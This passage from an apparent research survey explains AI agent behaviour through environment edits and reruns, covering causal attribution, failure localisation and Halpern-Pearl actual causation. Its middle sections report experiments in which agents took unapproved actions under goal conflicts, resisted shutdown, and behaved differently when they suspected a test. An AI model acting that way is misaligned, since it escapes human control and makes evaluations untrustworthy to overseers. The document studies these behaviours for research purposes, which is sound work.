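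P(unapproved action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + *c*₁ + … + *c*₁₂)))

The number *b* sets a starting rate for each model and scene, and each *c* is the effect of one feature's current setting. Adding about 0.69 to the sum doubles the odds, which raises a probability of 1% to about 2%, or 33% to about 50%. The equation adds the effects, so it wouldn't represent a pair of features like the country and the remark about misdescription, which mattered mainly in combination.

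The largest effects came from giving the agent a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's, telling it not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. Where a stated goal or a conflict had a clear effect, it increased unapproved actions in 92% of cases. Whether the action would achieve anything had little influence. This is some evidence that the agents weren't calculating consequences, though Järviniemi and colleagues warn that this feature was often easier to overlook than a threat or a conflict.

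Some of the unapproved actions were also mild. In one scene, conflicting goals made the newest Claude models much less likely to send an urgent email the user had requested. They often asked for clarification instead, which counted against them but may have been sensible.

The study also addresses a statistical problem that affects many experiments on rare misconduct. The first versions of the scenes typically produced no misconduct, so the researchers had to keep changing them until some appeared. Suppose a researcher tries 50 wordings of a scene that includes a threat, with 20 runs each, and the true rate of misconduct is 5% for every wording. There is a 98% chance that at least one wording will show a rate of 15% or more. If the researcher picks that wording, removes the threat and runs it again, the rate will probably fall towards 5% even if the threat had no effect.

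Fresh runs of the original scene would expose this. But a wording might also work only in combination with the threat, so Järviniemi and colleagues tuned their scenes on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. This makes comparisons between features fairer, but it doesn't make the scenes typical of ordinary use.

### Which step caused the failure?

When an agent fails after dozens of steps, developers often need to know which step to fix. Language models that only read the record are poor at identifying it. Shah reports that the best accuracy on a 2025 benchmark was about 14%.

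*AgenTracer* (2025) replaces the agent's actions with correct ones and replays the run to find the decisive error. The paper uses this method, along with deliberately inserted errors, to label more than 2,000 failures from six datasets, then trains a model to find such errors without replays. *DoVer* (2025) tests a guess about what went wrong by making a targeted change and rerunning the system. The system must be able to save and resume its progress, and part of DoVer's assessment depends on a language model's judgement.

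Canale and Soulis point out that a correction that works doesn't necessarily identify the original mistake. If an agent copies the wrong figure at step 2, a careful check at step 9 might correct the result, but step 9 didn't cause the error.

Shah avoids supplying correct actions and has the same model choose again. Suppose an agent reads a customer's message, decides to give a refund it shouldn't, and then issues it. If the agent makes this wrong decision 30% of the time, redrawing each step gives:

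| Step redrawn | Refund still issued |
|---|---|
| Reading the message | 30% |
| Deciding | 30% |
| Issuing the refund | 100% |

Reading the message appears to matter as much as the decision because redrawing that step also redraws every later one. Shah's rule therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing has a statistically clear effect, which here is the decision. But if the agent would back out at the last moment in 2% of reruns, enough reruns would make that effect statistically clear too, and the rule would wrongly pick the final step.

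Two steps can also share the blame for a failure. In one of Shah's tests, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each does so 30% of the time. Starting from a failed run, redrawing the first step, which also redraws the second, reduces the failure rate from 100% to 9%. Redrawing only the second reduces it to 30%. These reductions add up to 161 percentage points, more than the 91 points gained by redrawing both steps. Shapley values divide the 91 points between the steps, giving each 45.5. The program estimated 44 and 45. Shah tested the method only on artificial cases like this one, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

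Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined several tools of this kind, including DoVer and Shah's, and found none that reported how often an unedited replay matched the original run. Until developers measure that, they can't rule out that a faulty restart, rather than the edit, changed the outcome.

### Agents that suspect a test

Unlike a Breakout agent, a language-model agent may be able to recognise an experiment, because its training text describes many of them. If an edit makes a scene look artificial, the agent may respond to that instead of to the change the experimenter meant to test.

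Suppose an agent misbehaves in 30% of the runs where it believes the scene is real and in 5% of the runs where it suspects a test. Before any edit, it suspects a test in 20% of runs, so it misbehaves in 25% overall. If an edit only makes it suspect a test more often, in 60% of runs, misbehaviour will fall to 15%. An experimenter who didn't measure suspicion would attribute the drop to what the edit was meant to change.

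Suspicion can also go with more misbehaviour. In the shutdown experiment, Google DeepMind used a language model to check the agent's reasoning in runs where it didn't obey immediately. It looked for suggestions that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge, and found them in 33% of these runs without an advance warning and 89% with one. Combined with the compliance rates, this gives approximately:

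| Out of 1,000 runs | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed immediately | 70 | 840 |
| Did not, and suggested a hidden challenge | 307 | 142 |
| Did not, with no such suggestion | 623 | 18 |

The warning nearly eliminated the resistance that came without suspicion, but only halved the resistance that came with it. In many of the runs where the agent still resisted, it may therefore have been trying to solve a puzzle. The researchers don't report how often the agent had the same suspicion when it obeyed, which would be useful to know.

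The 2026 measurements vary by scene and model. In the investor scenario, Aditya and Gerson found that Kimi K2.5 mentioned a possible test in fewer than 10% of runs, and behaved almost the same in those runs as in the others. They concluded that it had noticed the artificial setting without working out what was being tested. Yet in one passage they quote, the model guesses that the scenario is about ethical decision-making, which is very close to what was being tested. The similar behavior is better evidence, but it comes from comparing runs after the fact, and an agent may suspect a test without mentioning it. Aditya and Gerson also left out the runs that mentioned a test, which can bias a comparison if an edit changes how many such runs there are.

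Järviniemi and colleagues also measured how their edits affected models' suspicion of being tested. Among the models whose reasoning they could read, the Claude 4.5 models mentioned being tested most often. A conflict of goals at most doubled the odds of this, which would raise a 20% rate to about 33%. Whether people would review the agent's actions and whether an unapproved action would work had effects of similar size. These two factors affected behaviour much less, so an edit that hardly changes what an agent does may still change how real the scene seems to it.

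One way to check for this is to change only the scene's appearance. Järviniemi and colleagues varied the label marking where the agent should write its reasoning, including one label that is common in published safety tests. That label had a small but measurable effect on the most capable models' behaviour, although it was irrelevant to the task.

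## What such explanations cannot show

Some limits remain even when the experimenter has fixed the seeds, the agent doesn't suspect a test, and the result has held up on fresh runs. They remain because editing the environment and rerunning the agent can answer only certain kinds of questions.

### More than one right answer

StayAlive moves left when the ball is at 100 and the paddle is at 120. If positions are whole numbers from 0 to 239, an experimenter can make it move right by moving the paddle to any of the 100 positions left of the ball, or the ball to any of the 119 positions right of the paddle. Each of these 219 changes is a strong explanation, and the definition provides no way to choose among them.

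This does no harm here, because a single comparison accounts for all 219. It matters more when the explanations implicate different people. Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist, and reruns show that it would have braked in time if the cyclist had carried a light, or if the speed limit had been lower. Both explanations are true, but the carmaker would prefer the first and the cyclist the second.

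*Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which almost everything counts as a cause. A robot at position 49 pushes a block from 50 to 52, while an obstacle stands behind the robot at 20. The usual definitions count the obstacle's position as a cause of the block's movement, because an obstacle directly in front of the block would have stopped it. The same would be true of an obstacle three million metres away. In Breakout, an experimenter could change the ball's path by putting almost any brick in its way, so nearly every brick could appear in a strong explanation.

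Their narrower definition counts the obstacle only in states where it could get in the way. In a 12-state version of the example, the obstacle counted in two states, both with it directly ahead. They also trained a program to recognise such states from recordings. In a small version of Breakout, the program misidentified the causes of the ball's movement 3.6% of the time, compared with 10% for the best alternative. This is useful for discarding irrelevant bricks, but explaining the ball's movement does not show why an agent moved the paddle.

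Another remedy is to decide beforehand what makes a good explanation. *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025) proposes five requirements: validity, reachability, recency, plausibility and certainty of outcome. RACCER's measures were designed to assess them, but someone still has to weigh the requirements against one another.

Gajcin also studies *semifactuals*, which describe a change that would have made no difference. "StayAlive would have moved left even if the paddle had been at 101" is a semifactual. Together with "it would have moved right if the paddle had been at 99", it shows that the agent's choice depends on the ball's position, which neither statement shows alone. In a user study, people rated Gajcin's semifactuals highly but understood the agent no better than people who saw semifactuals from a baseline method.

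### Causes with a back-up

Imagine a Breakout agent with two rules. When the ball is near, it follows the ball. Otherwise, it moves the paddle towards the column with the fewest bricks. At one moment the ball is near and to the left, the shortest column is also on the left, and the paddle moves left. The agent is following the ball, but changing one thing at a time won't reveal this:

| Edit | Following the ball? | Heading left for the column? | Moves left? |
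|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | no | yes |
| ball moved far away | no | yes | yes |
| shortest column moved to the right | yes | no | yes |
| both | no | no | no |

Suppose an agent follows the ball and has a rule about the column as a back-up. Moving the ball alone doesn't change the agent's action, because the column rule takes over, and moving the column alone doesn't change it either, because the agent is still following the ball. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*. The column rule would have been enough on its own, but the ball rule kept it from operating. An experimenter who makes both edits at once sees the behaviour change, but can't tell that the ball was the reason and the column only a back-up.

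Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of *actual causation*, meaning what caused a particular event, that deals with such cases. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplified it. In Halpern's standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken it instead. Suzy's throw counts as the cause because, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and then take away her throw, the bottle doesn't break.

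The same method works for the paddle. If we hold "heading left for the column" at its actual value, "no", and move the ball far away, the paddle no longer moves left, so the ball's position was a cause. Nothing we can hold fixed shows that the column was a cause, because the agent follows the ball wherever the column is.

In Halpern's version, *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold:

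- *X* = *x* and φ both happened.
- For some set of other variables *W*, holding them at their actual values *w* and changing *X* to some *x*′ prevents φ. In symbols, [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ.
- No smaller part of *X* would do.

*W* can be empty, so a single change that works on its own still identifies a cause. The last condition excludes irrelevant details such as the recoloured brick, which Tosch's strong explanations allow. When either of two active conditions would be enough on its own, as when a lightning strike and a dropped match both start a forest fire, Halpern's definition treats the two together as the cause and each as part of it.

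Changing one factor at a time can miss a cause when another factor would have produced the same outcome, and the mistake can be serious. In a loan example from *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), changing a rejected applicant's gender doesn't reverse the decision, because she would then have failed a credit check. Someone who ran only that test would wrongly clear the lender of discrimination. Holding fixed the fact that she didn't fail the check reveals her gender as a cause, whereas her credit score isn't a cause no matter what is held fixed.

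Halpern's definition still gives some odd answers. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a drink, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The definition counts the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, even though the victim would also have survived without it. Halpern suggests excluding abnormal scenarios, such as one in which the assassin adds poison without the antidote being there, but admits that he knows no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one.

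A bigger difficulty for black-box experiments is that "heading left for the column" is a fact about the agent, not something stored in the game. An experimenter who can edit only the game therefore cannot hold it fixed.

Describing the outcome more precisely sometimes avoids this problem. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated car that a neural network steers around obstacles. In one case, removing an obstacle didn't prevent a crash but changed how the car crashed. A test that recorded only "crashed" would have made the obstacle look irrelevant. Elimelech and colleagues counted two crashes as the same only if the car hit the same obstacle. In the Breakout case, an experimenter might similarly notice that the paddle stops under the column instead of under the ball.

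They then looked for the smallest set of obstacles that was enough to reproduce a crash with all the others gone. This isn't a full Halpern–Pearl analysis, and a set that is enough to cause a crash doesn't show which removals would prevent it. Its cost is instructive, though. They compared trying every subset of the obstacles the car had seen with a guided search, which first spends 200 runs estimating how much each obstacle matters. An obstacle scores 1 if removing it alone changes the crash, 1/2 if another has to go with it, and so on. The median numbers of runs were:

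| Obstacles on the track | Every subset | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 399 |

The guided search found a smallest set for all 32 crashes, although nothing guarantees this.

Halpern's full definition takes more computation to check. He proved that checking whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially longer as the number of variables grows. If the cause may consist of several variables, the experimenter must also rule out every smaller set. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern showed in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) that an earlier version of the definition was even harder to check. Suppose the experimenter can either freeze each of 20 other variables or leave it alone. Testing one new value of the suspected cause then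 involves about a million combinations, which would take two hours to rerun at Toybox's speed with 50 frames each. With 30 variables, it would take 86 days.

### Same behaviour, different rule

SmarterStayAlive keeps its paddle under the ball much as StayAlive does, except when the paddle is below an outermost column, where it moves further towards the wall. An experimenter who tests only the middle of the board will find that the same explanation fits both agents. Random testing helps, but if one edited state in twenty puts the paddle near a wall, a test of 50 random states still has about an 8% chance of missing the difference.

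Sometimes no experiment on an agent's surroundings would be enough to identify what caused its behaviour. Halpern discusses a lamp with three switches, *A*, *B* and *C*, each of which can be at −1, 0 or 1. The lamp might light up when at least two switches match, or when at least one of the three positions is unused. These rules agree in all 27 combinations, so flipping switches can't show which one the lamp follows. But they can differ about causes. When *A* is at 1 and *B* and *C* are at −1, *A* contributes nothing under the first rule, because *B* and *C* already match. Under the second rule, Halpern thinks it reasonable to call *A* a cause.

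This hardly matters to someone who only wants to predict the lamp, but it matters more to someone who plans to retrain or repair an agent, because two mechanisms that behave alike now may respond differently to the same repair.

The experimenter should test the agent where rival rules predict different actions. One edit that puts the ball and paddle under an outermost column can distinguish StayAlive from SmarterStayAlive, while a thousand edits that keep them in the middle can't. But someone has to think of the rival rule first, and there is no list of candidate rules for a trained network.

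### From one moment to a general rule

The agent Target considers the bricks only when the ball is close to its paddle. Suppose an experimenter removes some bricks while the ball is far away, runs the game for a few frames, and sees no change in Target's behavior. Target was ignoring the bricks at that moment, but the experimenter would be wrong to conclude that it always does.

Halpern separates claims about particular events, such as what caused one man's cancer, from general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". An edit and a rerun support only a claim about a particular event. A general claim about an agent needs further evidence:

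1. The experimenter states which situations the claim covers, for example "whenever the ball is falling".
2. They draw new states at random from those situations, instead of picking convenient ones.
3. They write down what the agent should do in each before running it.
4. They search for exceptions.

If the prediction holds in 300 random states, the experimenter can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of such states. But that 1% could include every state near a wall, so random sampling isn't enough. A search like AutoExp's could help find such failures by treating "the agent breaks the predicted rule" as the alternative behaviour and looking for edits that produce it.

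Rules that hold without exception may be unrealistic to expect. Chuck and colleagues suggest a variant of their definition in which a change must alter the outcome in at least a chosen percentage of states. An explanation given with this percentage would be more informative than one that worked once, provided the reader knows which states were used to calculate it.

### When the search finds nothing

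An unsuccessful search shows only that the edits it tried did not work at the moments it tried them. The explanation may require two changes at once, a value the search never tried, or a variable that was not listed for editing. AutoExp's 195 timed-out searches on trained agents are therefore not evidence that those agents' behaviour lacked a simple explanation.

A failed search can still be informative if its author reports what it covered. If 300 edits drawn at random from a stated range all fail, successful edits probably make up less than 1% of that range. A small enough space can be searched completely. With six obstacles, 64 runs cover every combination of removals, so if all of them fail, no combination of removals works, though moving the obstacles still might.

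Checking an outcome pair has a similar problem. The pair is valid only if the alternative outcome occurs somewhere in the agent's normal play. One sighting confirms this, but an observer who hasn't seen it yet can't tell whether more watching would reveal it.

No procedure can determine for every agent whether it will always hit the ball rather than miss it. Suppose an agent keeps its paddle under the ball while running any computer program *X*, one step per frame, and moves away to miss the ball if *X* finishes. Suppose also that the game can go on forever, with a new wall of bricks whenever the agent clears the old one, and that the agent has as much memory as *X* needs. The agent will then miss a ball if and only if *X* finishes. A procedure that could check every such agent could therefore determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do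 that.

Real agents and games have finite memory, so with fixed seeds a run must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself. This could take too long to wait for, because the bricks alone can be present or absent in 2¹⁰⁸ combinations, about 3 × 10³². In practice, the observer has to choose a stopping point and report it.

### Looking inside the agent

Anyone who can read StayAlive's three lines of code doesn't need experiments. The code shows what the agent will do in every state, and that it has no back-up rule and no special rule for the walls. This is the most favorable case for inspecting an agent's internals, but a trained network has no such lines to read.

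Experimenters with even partial access to an agent's internals can answer questions that outside experiments can't. In the imagined agent with two rules, they could switch off the column rule and show that the ball was the cause. They could also distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same behavior, or find a cue that nobody had thought to test.

Déletang and colleagues intervened only on the agent's surroundings and behaviour, but they note that an analyst could also intervene on its internal state. Their simulator can already edit the agent's memory. In their memory maze, an analyst could take the memory from a run where the starting tile was grass and put it into a run where the tile was sand. If the agent then turned in the direction indicated by grass, its memory must have been carrying the direction. Their experiment, which pushed the agent to the opposite wall, can suggest this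 only by ruling out that the agent's position carried the direction.

Interpreting evidence from inside a network depends on experiments outside it. Suppose a group of activations rises whenever the floor is sand. In the maze where sand always went with a reward on the same side, those activations might represent the floor or the reward, and the analyst has to change the two separately to find out which. The analyst also has to alter the activations and rerun the agent, because a network can carry information that it doesn't use. Altering activations, like editing a game, may put the network in a state it would never reach by itself.

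Outside experiments work on closed agents of any design, and they give more direct evidence than reading the internals on questions like "does this agent follow the floor or the reward?" Reading the internals is worth the extra work for questions about a back-up rule, a repair, or what the agent might do in situations too numerous to test.

Some recent work does a little of both, such as the Go experiments in *Prism* and Macar and colleagues' edits to a language model's reasoning. Neither gives complete access, because the Go agent was built around the concepts that the researchers edited, and a model's written reasoning is only part of its computation.

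Explanations from either source can be scored by how well they predict what the agent does after new edits, the standard that Karvonen and colleagues apply to language models. However, an explanation can score well and still fail consistently in one kind of state. If one edited state in twenty puts the paddle near a wall, "it keeps its paddle under the ball" could predict SmarterStayAlive's behavior correctly about 95% of the time, with every error near a wall. A list of the errors would be more useful than the score, because it would show the experimenter where to look next.
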